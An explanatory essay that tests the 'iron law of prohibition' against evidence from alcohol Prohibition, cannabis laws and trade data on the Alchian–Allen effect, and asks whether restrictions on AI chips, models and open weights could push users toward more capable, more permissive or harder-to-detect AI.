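# Does enforcement against restricted AI capabilities produce stronger and harder-to-detect versions? Testing the iron law of prohibition on AI

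## The iron law of prohibition and its AI version

The iron law of prohibition is the claim that the more intense the enforcement against a banned product, the more potent the product becomes. It came out of American arguments over drug policy in the 1980s. Its supporters have since applied it to alcohol in the 1920s, cannabis, crack cocaine and, most often in recent years, fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has largely replaced heroin in the United States. Governments and companies now restrict some artificial intelligence (AI) models, the chips that run them and the accounts used to access them. Some writers on AI expect these restrictions to backfire in the same way, with people getting the restricted capabilities anyway, in forms that are stronger or harder to detect.

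### Where the law came from

Mark Thornton wrote the first version as a graduate student. In Mises Wire's *Want to Make Drugs Less Lethal?*, he dates the paper to the mid-1980s and describes it as a simple application of the Alchian–Allen effect. Under this effect, adding the same fixed cost to a high-grade and a low-grade product makes the high-grade one relatively cheaper. For drugs, the fixed cost was the risk of getting caught. The *Journal of Political Economy* twice asked for revisions but never accepted the paper.

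The name came from Richard Cowan, who later ran the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws. In December 1986, he published "How the Narcs Created Crack" in *National Review*, about the then-new smokable form of cocaine. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) recounts his argument that outlawing the drug gave sellers a reason to keep volume down, and quotes his rule as "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become". Jeffrey Singer, a witness before a House subcommittee in March 2023, stated it as "The harder the law enforcement, the harder the drug."

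Thornton turned the student paper into a dissertation in 1989 and then a book, *The Economics of Prohibition* (1991), which argues that black markets give producers a reason to make both drugs and alcohol stronger. In a review of the book, David Henderson, an economist who also favoured legalisation, praised the reasoning on potency but found the alcohol data inadequate to support it. Thornton's *Potency of Illegal Drugs* (1998), published in the *Journal of Drug Issues*, made the theory easier to test by adding the prediction that if prohibition drives potency up, legalisation should bring it back down.

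Researchers in addiction medicine mostly cite a later article, *Today's fentanyl crisis* (2017), which Leo Beletsky wrote with Corey Davis of the Network for Public Health Law for the peer-reviewed *International Journal of Drug Policy*. They argued that efforts to cut off the opioid supply had pushed the market from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl, much as Prohibition had pushed drinkers from beer to spirits. Davis told Undark that they wrote the paper quickly and that its analyses were not particularly nuanced, which Davis thought was part of its appeal. Other researchers cited it more than 200 times within six years. The idea is now common enough in medicine that *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents*, a study from British Columbia, mentions fentanyl's replacement of heroin in passing as a prime example of the law.

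### Three claims under one name

Cowan wrote about drugs becoming more potent, while Beletsky and Davis wrote about "ever-more compact substitutes". The difference matters because the iron law combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

The iron law of prohibition holds that enforcement raises potency and favours products that are easier to hide. Thornton treated concealment as the reason for potency, writing in a July 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product and that bulky beer was therefore at a greater disadvantage than whiskey. For liquor, strength and concealment go together because a bottle of whiskey holds far more alcohol than the same bottle filled with beer.

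They do not always go together. In the 2000s police in the country of Georgia made heavy use of urine tests to catch drug users. The standard kits did not cover buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat addiction, and its use spread rapidly. Home-made injectable stimulants that the kits also missed, at least at first, spread as well. *Policing, massive street drug testing and poly-substance use chaos in Georgia* gives this gap in the tests an important part in the story. What helped these drugs was that a test came back negative, which has nothing to do with strength per gram. (The home-made drugs were also cheap, at $5–7 a dose, so the tests cannot take all the blame.)

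The remaining claim, that enforcement defeats its own purpose, is about total harm. Thornton wrote in a 1991 paper that the iron law "reduces or outweighs" the benefits of lower alcohol consumption, but a ban defeats itself only if those benefits are outweighed. If a ban halves drinking and makes each remaining drink slightly more dangerous, potency has risen and the benefit is smaller than supporters hoped, but the ban has still reduced harm. Showing that a ban defeated itself requires comparing all the harm it prevented with all the harm it caused, and a rise in potency is only one part of that comparison.

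The version of the iron law worth testing on AI is that enforcement tends to push potency above the level it would otherwise have reached. A universal law would be disproved by a single counterexample. Keith Humphreys, a psychologist at Stanford, told Undark that anything called an iron law "has to hold everywhere", and he called this one an "opinion with no empirical foundation". Beletsky said in 2022 that it is a useful rule of thumb and "not an ironclad law".

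### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, not from rules written by a programmer. During training, developers run very large amounts of text, images or other data through the program and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

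Many developers keep a model's weights private and run the model on their own servers, which users reach through a website or an app. The company can record an exchange, block it or close the user's account. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer cannot reverse such a release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from developers' loss of control once weights are public, and concludes that export controls can still work only at certain chokepoints.

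Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts and have staff investigate suspicious ones. All of these work together when the model runs on the company's servers. With an open-weight model, the filters and monitoring run only if the user chooses to run them, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes misuse of open-weight models as "unmonitorable" and the models themselves as beyond any single developer's control.

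### How governments and companies restrict AI

Restrictions on AI act at different points. Export controls stop firms from selling the most powerful AI chips to buyers in certain countries. Governments can also order a developer to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most capable models from the American company Anthropic. Corgea, a software-security vendor, wrote that the order cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and that the department lifted it three weeks later. Developers close the accounts of people who break their rules, and some refuse service to entire countries. Legislators and institutions ban named tools, for instance by forbidding public bodies to buy them. Some proposals would limit the release of models, including their weights.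 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft US bill that would let the government block a model it considers unsafe.

None of this amounts to prohibition of the kind applied to drugs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that American policy towards Chinese models consisted of technical defences, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors, with no blanket ban. A ban had been under discussion. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) described the fight that followed as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. The chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open weights. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight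 Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounted, with some scorn, that OpenAI and Google signed the letter some days late and Anthropic did not sign.

According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), Anthropic instead proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Evidence on the AI version of the iron law must therefore come from partial restrictions, some of which lasted only weeks.

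### What "potency" could mean for a model

The potency of alcohol is a single number, the percentage of alcohol by volume, which also determines how much liquid a smuggler must carry per drink. AI models have no such number. Copying a model or moving it across a border costs almost nothing. People who call one model "stronger" than another may mean any of three properties.

Capability is how well a model performs a task, including a harmful one. A model that can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software is more capable at hacking than one that can only explain what such a flaw is.

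Efficiency is capability per unit of computing power, memory or money. If a new model gets the same score on a programming test as last year's model but runs on a laptop instead of a rack of specialised chips, it is more efficient, even if it can't do anything new. Efficiency is the closest match to a drug's effect per gram.

Permissiveness is how readily a model carries out requests that its developer meant it to refuse. For example, an open-weight model might refuse to write a phishing email (a fraudulent message designed to steal passwords). Retraining it until it writes one on request makes it more permissive but no smarter, and it still needs the same hardware.

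The three can move in different directions. A small model that fits on a phone may be very efficient but much less capable than the best model on a company's servers. So, for example, evidence that engineers who are short of chips build more efficient models is not evidence that people who lose access to a chatbot end up with one that refuses less.

### Four predictions

The iron law gives four predictions about AI. Testing each one requires a comparison with what would have happened without enforcement. Figures from before and after a ban do not provide that comparison, because potency can rise for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Humphreys gives the example of cigarettes, which manufacturers enriched with nicotine to make more money while tobacco was legal. Caulkins and Humphreys (2023), in *New Drugs, Old Misery*, add cannabis, which became much more potent as American states liberalised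 their laws. In support of the iron law, Econlib's *The Economics Behind the U.S. Government's Unwinnable War on Drugs* cites a finding by Thornton that federal spending on interdiction explains 93 percent of the increase in marijuana's potency. But a statistical fit cannot by itself rule out other causes in the same years, such as better growing methods.

The iron law is harder to test on AI because models become more capable and cheaper to run every year, with or without enforcement. Almost any restriction will therefore be followed by stronger AI. A useful test compares the developers and users affected by a restriction with unaffected ones over the same months, or with the trend that was already under way.

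Taken literally, the iron law predicts that people under a restriction will end up using more capable models. There is reason to expect the reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a user who loses access to a closed model and downloads an open one will normally get a less capable model. The prediction fails if restricted users end up with models no more capable than they would have had without the restriction. It could still hold if the restriction sped up the development of open models, in which case the gap should close faster than it was already closing.

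Restrictions may also raise efficiency. Some forum writers argue that developers who cannot buy more chips have to get more out of the ones they own, which speeds up software progress. One way to test this is to compare them with developers who have all the chips they want. If both groups' computing needs per task fall equally fast over the same period, scarcity is not driving the improvement.

The prediction about permissiveness is that people who lose a model with strong safeguards move to models with weak ones or none. It would count against this prediction if the replacements refused harmful requests about as often as the original, or if altered copies with the refusals trained out appeared just as quickly and found just as many users for models nobody had restricted.

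The fourth prediction is that restrictions will make AI use harder to detect, as users leave company servers for private machines, borrowed accounts or foreign services. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a version of this argument, that restricting access to open weights may reduce visibility without a matching reduction in risk. Evidence that restricted users mostly stay on services that keep logs and can act on them would count against the prediction. It is the hardest of the four to test because detected use would fall whether people had stopped or had successfully hidden their use. Telling the two apart requires a measure that does not depend on catching anyone, such as an anonymous survey.

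## Why a fixed cost per unit favours stronger products

The Alchian–Allen effect, which Thornton applied to drugs, comes from *University Economics*, a 1964 textbook by Armen Alchian and William Allen. In 1978 Borcherding and Silberberg, in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, explained it with a reader's letter to a Seattle newspaper asking why shops in an apple-growing state sold such small, old apples. Suppose a good apple costs 10 cents in Seattle and a poor one 5 cents, so that one good apple costs as much as two poor ones. Shipping any apple to the East costs another 5 cents. Eastern shoppers therefore pay 15 cents for a good apple and 10 cents for a poor one, so a good apple costs them only as much as one and a half poor ones. Both kinds cost more than in Seattle, but the good apple is cheaper relative to the poor one, so easterners will choose it more often.

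### From relative prices to the cost of an effect

If a high-grade product costs H, a low-grade product costs L, and the same cost t is added to each, the ratio of their prices falls from H / L to (H + t) / (L + t). It falls because t is a larger share of the smaller price. As t grows, the ratio approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the high grade becomes cheaper relative to the low grade but still costs more. Mises Wire's *Why the Drug War Makes Drugs More Potent* adds $5 of transport to apples priced at $5 and $10 and wrongly concludes that the better apples are now cheaper to buy, although they cost $15 against $10.

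For an illegal product, t is the cost of getting one litre or one kilo past the police. Some of it is cash. Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, give the example of a corrupt airport official who charges $5,000 a kilo and cannot test purity. The bribe comes to $10,000 per kilo of actual drug at 50 percent purity, but only about $5,600 at 90 percent. The rest of t is risk, meaning the chance of arrest multiplied by the loss an arrest would cause. Henderson explains the incentive to sell stronger products to non-economists with the saying that one might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb.

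The apple formula is about price, though, and the iron law is about strength. A fixed cost per bottle favours fine wine over cheap wine, and fine wine is usually no stronger. Hoffer, in *How Fixed-Rate Excise Taxes Can Produce Unintended Harm*, gets from one to the other by treating potency as the "upgrade" that buyers of alcohol, cigarettes and drugs choose. That is reasonable for buyers who mainly want the effect. What matters to them is the cost per unit of effect:

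(price + t) / strength

In an invented example, beer costs $1 a litre and has a strength of 5, while spirits cost $12 a litre and have a strength of 40. Without smuggling costs, beer is the cheaper way to get drunk, at $0.20 per unit of effect against $0.30 for spirits. A smuggling cost of $2 a litre raises the cost per unit to $0.60 for beer but only $0.35 for spirits, which makes spirits cheaper.

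The two are equal when (1 + t) / 5 = (12 + t) / 40. Multiplying both sides by 40 gives 8 + 8t = 12 + t, so t is 4/7 of a dollar, or about $0.57.

| Smuggling cost per litre (invented figures) | Beer, per unit of effect | Spirits, per unit of effect |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| $0.57 | $0.31 | $0.31 |
| $2 | $0.60 | $0.35 |
| $10 | $2.20 | $0.55 |

Spirits become the cheaper source of alcohol because each smuggled litre contains eight times as much alcohol as a litre of beer. The $2 therefore adds only 5 cents per unit of effect to spirits, compared with 40 cents to beer. The lowest price per unit still rises from 20 cents to 35, so the same mechanism should lead to less drinking as well as stronger drink, though the formula doesn't show how much less.

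A drinker who cared only about alcohol would buy only beer below $0.57 and only spirits above it. *Perfect Substitutes* (Vedrashko and Smith, 1998) proves a general version for trade between two countries. If one unit of the better good is worth a fixed number of units of the poorer one, and people in both countries consume both, traders will ship only the better good. Most drinkers also care about taste and how quickly they get drunk, so a partial shift to spirits is more likely.

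### When the result fails

The $2 in the example is the same for every litre. A cost proportional to price does not have the same effect. Nesbit (2018), in *Excise Taxation and Product Quality Substitution*, compares two taxes on a $40 wine and a $10 wine. A tax of $10 a bottle raises the prices to $50 and $20, which cuts the price ratio from 4 to 2.5. A 100 percent tax raises them to $80 and $20, which leaves the ratio at 4.

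Part of the cost of seizure is proportional to the value of the goods. A smuggler who loses one cargo in ten has to buy about 11 percent more stock to deliver the same amount, which raises the cost of the goods by the same percentage for beer and whiskey. Only the other losses, such as the truck, the fine or the time in prison, can be the same per litre for both drinks.

Lawmakers could also remove the effect by tying penalties to strength or to the pure weight of the drug. Suppose the expected penalty were 5 cents per unit of strength instead of $2 a litre. It would add $0.25 to a litre of beer and $2 to a litre of spirits. The cost per unit of strength would rise by 5 cents for both, to $0.25 for beer and $0.35 for spirits, so beer would stay cheaper per unit. According to Nesbit, weight and packaging affected the legal consequences in American marijuana enforcement, but the level of THC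 (the main intoxicating compound) did not, and in most cases nobody tested for it.

The cost must also recur with each unit to favour stronger products. Cowen and Tabarrok (1995), in *Good Grapes and Bad Lobsters*, point out that an entry fee for consuming at all does not have this effect. A drinker who pays an illegal bar $50 a year for membership, and ordinary prices after that, faces the same choice between beer and spirits as before. It matters just as much whether restrictions on AI chips, accounts and copied models add a cost to each unit or only an entry fee.

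Some buyers want the weak product. A person who likes a beer with lunch may stop drinking at lunch rather than switch to vodka. Economists have argued over how much this limits the theory. John Gould and Joel Segall showed in 1969 that the effect does not follow from the law of demand once buyers can also spend their money on a third good. Borcherding and Silberberg accepted the point but replied that when two goods are close substitutes, switching between them should outweigh any effect of the third good. They also assumed that buyers' real income stays constant. A ban lowers real income by raising prices, and people who feel poorer often choose the cheaper grade. Nesbit concludes that theory cannot settle which influence is greater, so it has to be measured.

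Makers also have to be able to produce the stronger version. Home brewers without a still, for example, cannot meet demand for spirits. Producers who can may face rising costs as they expand, which may raise the stronger product's price enough to cancel its advantage. Nesbit describes a model by Laura Razzolini, William Shughart and Robert Tollison in which a fixed cost per unit is certain to favour the stronger product only under perfect competition and constant costs. Under other assumptions, the weaker product can become relatively cheaper.

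Heroin fits the theory less well, because traffickers can make it purer and often don't. Given how bribes work, large shipments should be close to pure. Reuter and Caulkins report that in Turkey, between 1999 and 2003, the average purity of large seizures never rose much above 50 percent, even for those of more than 10 kilos. In Germany in 2002, only 41 percent of seizures over 100 grams were more than 20 percent pure. Purer shipments are easier to hide, so seizures may understate the purity of what gets through. Reuter and Caulkins think this bias may be slight, because many seizures come from investigating people rather than searching cargo.

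Heroin purity may be low partly because buyers cannot check quality. A wholesale buyer often relies on a "taster" who snorts a little, which exposes an outright fake but not a moderate dilution. The chain from a refiner in Afghanistan to a user in London may have eight links, and only the user finds out that the heroin is weak, without knowing who diluted it. A seller who adds filler therefore makes money at once and is seldom blamed. Reuter and Caulkins present low purity as a puzzle they have not solved, and it is a serious problem for anyone who expects enforcement to raise purity automatically.

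The argument also depends on tougher enforcement raising t. Between 1980 and 2000, the number of Americans incarcerated for drug offences rose tenfold, while cocaine and heroin prices fell by about 80 percent, according to Reuter and Caulkins. Prices might have fallen further without the arrests, but the number of prisoners is still a poor measure of the cost that enforcement adds to each gram.

### Tests on ordinary goods

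Freight is a useful test of the theory because it adds a cost to goods without anyone intending to change their quality. *Shipping the Good Apples Out* (Hummels and Skiba, 2003) uses 1994 customs records for imports into the United States and five South American countries, covering more than 5,000 categories of goods. It compares the prices, before freight, that the same exporting country charged for the same category in different destinations. It treats a higher average price as a sign of a better mix of goods.

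They first checked whether freight is a fixed cost per unit and found that it partly is. A good that cost 10 percent more cost about 6 percent more to ship, whereas the increase would be 0 percent under a purely fixed charge and 10 percent under a purely proportional one. They then estimated that doubling the freight cost raised the average price of the goods shipped by 80 to 141 percent. Tariffs, which are proportional to value, had the opposite effect. A 1 percent rise in the tariff factor (one plus the tariff rate) lowered the average price by roughly 1.5 to 2.6 percent. This also fits the theory, because a tariff makes the fixed freight charge a smaller part of the final price. The freight effect appeared in every broad group of products and was largest where prices varied most.

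Hummels and Skiba also considered whether the exporters might be monopolists charging each country as much as its buyers would pay. That would explain the freight result only if export prices were about 34 times the cost of production. *A Test of the Alchian-Allen Conjecture with Transaction-level Trade Data* found the same two patterns in individual import records from Kosovo, where import prices rose with transport costs and fell with tariffs.

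Later work has made the trade evidence less clear. Takechi (2019), in *Quality Sorting, Alchian–Allen Effect, and Geography*, notes that distant markets may get better goods because the makers of better goods are the ones that export that far. Ordinary regressions on export prices cannot separate this from the price effect. Lashkaripour (2020), in *Weight-Based Quality Specialization*, found that better versions of a product are often heavier. One Nikon camera in the data weighed three times as much as another and cost about five times as much. Heavier items cost more to ship, so freight per item is close to proportional to price, and the price effect disappears when the two are proportional. But value per kilo, the closest measure in trade statistics to a drug's potency, still rose with distance in Lashkaripour's data.

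Import quotas are more like a ban than freight costs are, because they limit quantity directly. Hummels and Skiba cite several studies of quotas, most of which found that quality rose in the first years after a quota began, but the improvement did not last.

Nesbit reviews studies of taxes on cigarettes, fuel and drink, which show smaller and more mixed effects. A 10-cent rise in the tax on a gallon of gasoline raised the market share of premium gasoline by 1.6 percentage points. The average American wine tax, 71 cents a gallon, raised the share of imported wine by 1.35 points, while taxes proportional to price had no significant effect. For cigarettes, a study of 1990 to 1994 found that every 3 cents of state tax per pack raised the market share of premium brands by one percentage point. Another study, covering 812 supermarkets and 32 tax increases from 2001 to 2006, found no shift to premium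 brands. Taxes were higher by then and the industry more concentrated, so both results may be right for their periods.

Chiou and Muehlegger (2014) found that sales of cheap cigarettes rose immediately after a tax increase, which is consistent with the income argument. They found only suggestive evidence of a shift to more expensive ones in the long run. *The choice of discount brand cigarettes* used surveys of smokers and linked a narrower price gap to fewer people choosing discount brands in Canada, but found no significant effect in the United States.

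One of the cigarette studies in Nesbit's review measured something close to potency. William Evans and Matthew Farrelly found that smokers facing higher taxes switched to cigarettes with more tar and nicotine. Adults smoked fewer cigarettes, but their daily intake of tar and nicotine did not change. A modest tax on a legal product produced the pattern that the iron law's supporters have in mind.

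A change in who is buying can look like the same effect. At Clemson University, the football fans who travelled furthest bought the best seats. According to Nesbit, the critics Anderson and Kjar object that only rich or devoted fans make a long trip, and that these fans would have wanted good seats anyway. Similarly, if a ban makes casual drinkers stop while heavy drinkers carry on with their usual spirits, the average drink gets stronger even though nobody has switched drinks.

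### Price, concealment and substitution

Concealment is a separate reason for potency to rise. The price effect would operate even if smugglers could hide nothing and police stopped one vehicle in ten at random and fined the driver by the litre. Concealment matters when police are less likely to find a smaller load. Reuter and Caulkins observe that 2 kilos of heroin are much easier to hide than 4, especially for couriers who swallow it. A stronger drug then reduces the chance of getting caught and also spreads the losses from getting caught over more doses.

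With whiskey and heroin, the price effect and the need for concealment favour the same product, so Nesbit warns that concealment can confound a test of the price effect. In other cases the two can favour different products, as they did with Georgia's urine tests. Sniffer dogs also give smugglers a reason to prefer a drug with little smell, even if it is weak.

Substitution, where one substance replaces another, is a different case because the Alchian–Allen effect compares two grades of one product. Reuter and Caulkins mention the common claim that prohibition moved Pakistan and Thailand from opium to heroin, which is more compact. But the two drugs also differ in how people take them and in what it takes to make them, and either difference could matter more than the smuggling cost. A new drug can also take over because it is cheaper to produce or because the old one has run short, and potency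 may then rise with no change in t. Even if enforcement did favour heroin over opium, traffickers in Turkey still shipped the heroin at about half strength.

Each of these effects would come from a different kind of enforcement. A higher fine per litre, with no extra searching, changes relative prices. Better scanners favour products that the scanners miss. Destroying poppy fields makes both opium and heroin scarce, which gives traffickers a reason to sell a drug that needs no poppies, whatever its strength.

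## Potency under alcohol Prohibition and cannabis laws

Supporters of the iron law usually start with American Prohibition, which banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933. In response, critics usually point to cannabis, which became stronger for decades while it was illegal and has continued to get stronger in states that legalised it.

### Beer and whiskey prices

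The figures that supporters of the iron law quote most often come from Thornton's 1991 paper for the Cato Institute. Thornton wrote that during Prohibition, beer prices rose by more than 700 percent and brandy prices by 433 percent, but spirit prices by only 270 percent. He took the prices from *Prohibition Still at Its Worst* (Fisher, 1928). Irving Fisher, a Yale economist and the leading academic supporter of Prohibition, had collected them to show that drink had become too expensive for most families.

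Fisher compared prices per quart in 1916 and 1928. The 1916 prices, except for beer, came from the advertised price lists of two New York stores. The 1928 prices were averages of reports from 12 of the 25 regional Prohibition administrators, whose districts ranged from New England to Hawaii but did not include New York. Lager rose from 10 cents to 80 cents, rye whiskey from $1.70 to $7.00, and gin from 95 cents to $5.90.

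Thornton's categories are imprecise. His figure for "brandies" matches the average increase for brandy and three wines (port, sherry and claret). His figure for spirits is close to the average of five products. Three of them (corn whiskey, synthetic gin and a moonshine called "White Mule") had no 1916 price of their own, so Fisher compared them with the old price of better liquor. The two spirits with prices in both years rose by about 310 percent (rye) and 520 percent (gin). Beer still rose the most, but the gap between beer and spirits is smaller than in Thornton's figures of 700 and 270 percent.

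The theory is about the cost of getting an effect, so these prices are best compared per unit of alcohol. If beer was 5 percent alcohol and spirits 45 percent in both years, a quart of pure alcohol cost $2.00 as lager and $3.78 as rye in 1916. In 1928 it cost $16.00 as lager, $15.56 as rye and $8.78 as corn whiskey. Per unit of alcohol, beer had gone from about half the price of rye to slightly more than rye and nearly twice the price of corn whiskey. The theory predicts this shift if every quart costs about the same to get past the police. Home brew, which nobody had to move past the police, sold for 60 cents a quart, a quarter less than lager.

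### How much people drank, and of what

Thornton's evidence that drinkers responded to these prices was about spending. Americans had spent roughly equal amounts on beer and spirits before Prohibition, but during it they spent most of the money on spirits. Henderson objected that spending is price times quantity, and only quantity matters for the argument. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it barely weakens the conclusion. Beer's share of spending fell even though its price rose faster than the price of spirits, so its share of the quantity must have fallen even further.

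Nobody kept sales records for the illegal alcohol trade, so its size has to be estimated. The standard estimates come from the economist Clark Warburton's 1932 book. *The Economic Aspects of Prohibition* estimates drinking in three ways: from sources of production, from death rates and from arrests for drunkenness. Deaths and arrests indicate how much people drank but not whether they drank beer or whiskey, so the split between the two depends mainly on the production estimates. According to Thornton, Warburton thought the production estimates might be too low for spirits.

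Levine and Reinarman (1991), in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, quote Warburton's estimates that beer drinking per person fell by about 70 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30, while wine rose by about 65 percent and spirits by about 10 percent. They also combine Warburton's estimates with another historian's figures for the years before and after Prohibition. The table gives their results in gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 and over. The last column shows average strength, calculated by dividing the alcohol by the volume of drink and assuming that beer was as strong in 1925 and 1930 as in 1915.

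| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 7.5% |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | about 15% |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 7.5% |

On these figures the average drink roughly doubled in strength under Prohibition, and by 1945 it was back where it had started.

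Other published figures are less reliable. Thornton wrote that most estimates put the potency of Prohibition-era products at 150 percent or more of the normal level, or at least 1.5 times as strong. Undark reported this as an increase of 150 percent, which would make them 2.5 times as strong. Thornton based the claim on a 1963 history by Henry Lee that mentions beer of 19 percent alcohol and spirits of 85 percent, which are striking examples but not averages. A later Cato Institute commentary puts distilled alcohol and fortified wine at almost 90 percent of alcohol consumption after Prohibition, up from 40 percent. But in Levine and Reinarman's table, even spirits and all types of wine together made up only 79 percent in 1925 and 73 percent in 1930.

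Most of the increase in strength came from the disappearance of beer. Between 1915 and 1930, the average person's yearly alcohol intake fell by 1.1 gallons from beer and rose by only 0.1 gallons from spirits. Warburton may have undercounted spirits, but actual consumption would have to be about twice his estimate for spirits to have replaced all the alcohol lost from beer.

Some beer drinkers probably never switched to liquor. Fisher argued that only the richest fifth of the population could afford bootleg liquor, and Levine and Reinarman also place the growth in liquor drinking mainly in the middle class. If so, part of the change was in who was drinking, as workers who used to buy beer in saloons drank less while better-off people kept drinking cocktails.

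Smuggling does seem to have favoured liquor. *Enforcement*, part of the federal Wickersham Commission's report on how well Prohibition was working, found that most of the drink smuggled into the country was whiskey, although a considerable quantity of beer also came from Canada. But Prohibition also led drinkers to spirits for a reason unrelated to smuggling. Strong alcohol was still legal for industrial and medical use, while legal beer could contain no more than 0.5 percent alcohol. Some of the strong alcohol reached drinkers, including industrial alcohol that manufacturers had poisoned on government orders. Sales of medicinal alcohol, which was 95 percent pure, rose by 400 percent between 1923 and 1931, according to Thornton.

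There is also a problem with timing. If tougher enforcement makes products stronger, drink should have kept getting stronger as enforcement expanded. The annual budget of the Bureau of Prohibition tripled during the 1920s, from $4.4 million to $13.4 million. Yet Warburton's figures, as Thornton reports them, have beer consumption rising by 463 percent between 1921 and 1929 and spirits by 520 percent, so the balance between the two hardly moved. The ban itself drove people away from beer, and the extra agents seem to have added little. (Bootlegging may have grown as fast as the budget, in which case the risk per gallon never went up. Nobody measured it.)

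### Total drinking, and the return of beer

Total drinking fell at first. Thornton dates the low point to 1921, with a steady rise afterwards. It is less clear how far below the old level drinking remained at the end of the decade. Thornton cites Warburton's estimate of a fall of perhaps 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30, while Levine and Reinarman's table implies nearly 40 percent between 1915 and 1930. Fisher's *The stock market crash* put drinking at only 10 to 15 percent of its earlier level, which is hard to reconcile with Fisher's own count of arrests for drunkenness. Arrests fell from 192 per 10,000 people in 1916 to 68 in 1920 but were back up to 140 by 1925. Fisher thought that police had become stricter, arresting about 70 percent of drunks instead of 55 percent. Even with that correction, drunkenness in 1925 was more than half its 1916 level.

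Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, point to a smaller effect. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found an average of 7.3 deaths per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the rate had been falling since 1908, and by 1919 it had almost reached its 1920 level. After allowing for other influences, they estimate that Prohibition reduced the rate by only 10 to 20 percent. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* also relies on indirect measures and concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

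So Prohibition probably did reduce drinking, by an uncertain amount, while it made the average drink stronger, as the theory predicts.

Repeal provides the best evidence from Prohibition for the iron law. In April 1933, 3.2 percent beer became legal in most of the country, eight months before spirits did. *Return of Beer*, a newspaper report from that month, described drinkers in Washington who had given up rough bootleg gin for beer, and a 30 percent fall in arrests for drunkenness. Younger drinkers, who had never tasted proper legal beer, liked it least. By 1935 Americans were getting as much alcohol from beer as from spirits, and by 1945 they were getting 50 percent more from beer.

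Beer had been gaining on spirits for decades before 1920. Prohibition interrupted this move towards weaker drink, which resumed when the ban ended. Total drinking was about the same in 1935 as in 1930, so the return of beer reflected a change in what people drank rather than an increase in how much they drank. It is hard to explain both the shift away from beer and the shift back to it by anything other than the ban.

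### Cannabis prices in strict states

Cannabis has had no such return to weaker products. *Legal Pot Is More Potent Than Ever* (Hilzenrath, 2023) reports that the THC content of cannabis was commonly below 1.5 percent decades ago and that many varieties now contain more than 30 percent. Some products exceed 90 percent, but these are concentrates, a different kind of product from the dried plant.

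Much of the rise happened under prohibition, but the national trend cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of better growing methods.

Comparing states at a single moment avoids this problem. Lawson and Nesbit did so in 2013 with prices from the website PriceofWeed.com. They found that medium- and high-quality cannabis was more expensive relative to low-quality cannabis in states that enforced their possession laws more strictly. They concluded that buyers in those states had stronger demand for the better grades, as the Alchian–Allen effect predicts.

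The evidence for the theory here is that strong cannabis became relatively more expensive, whereas during Prohibition it was that strong drink became relatively cheaper. The relative prices moved in opposite directions because different people bore the risk. A bootlegger's risk is part of the price the customer pays, but a possession law puts the risk on the customer, so the price doesn't include it.

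In an invented example, an ounce of ordinary cannabis costs $100 and an ounce of good cannabis costs $300, and buyers count the risk of being caught with an ounce of either as another $100. Including that risk, the full costs are $200 and $400, so the good kind costs twice as much instead of three times. More people then want it, and sellers raise its price to $330. The ratio of the two prices rises from 3 to 3.3, but the ratio of the full costs is still only 2.15.

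But good cannabis would also reach $330 if strict policing made it harder to grow, and in that case people would buy less of it. Buyers in strict states might also be richer or have different tastes. The price difference is therefore consistent with the effect but doesn't show that it happened. Showing that would require data on how much of each grade people bought, which a list of prices doesn't include.

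### What happened after legalisation

*The Effects of Medical Marijuana Laws on Potency* (2014) comes close to testing Thornton's prediction that legalisation would lower potency. It used 39,157 cannabis samples that police seized in 51 American jurisdictions between 1990 and 2010. It compared the change in THC content in places that legalised medical cannabis with the change over the same years in places that did not, which removes any increase common to both groups.

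Potency was about half a percentage point higher after legalisation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Laws that allowed dispensaries raised potency by about one percentage point, which was significant. The increase came mainly from sinsemilla, a high-potency seedless form of cannabis, taking a larger share of the market.

The effects are small, and what police seize may differ from what dispensaries sell. Medical legalisation was also partial, since most buyers still had no legal supply and federal law banned cannabis. But there is no sign of the fall in potency that Thornton predicted.

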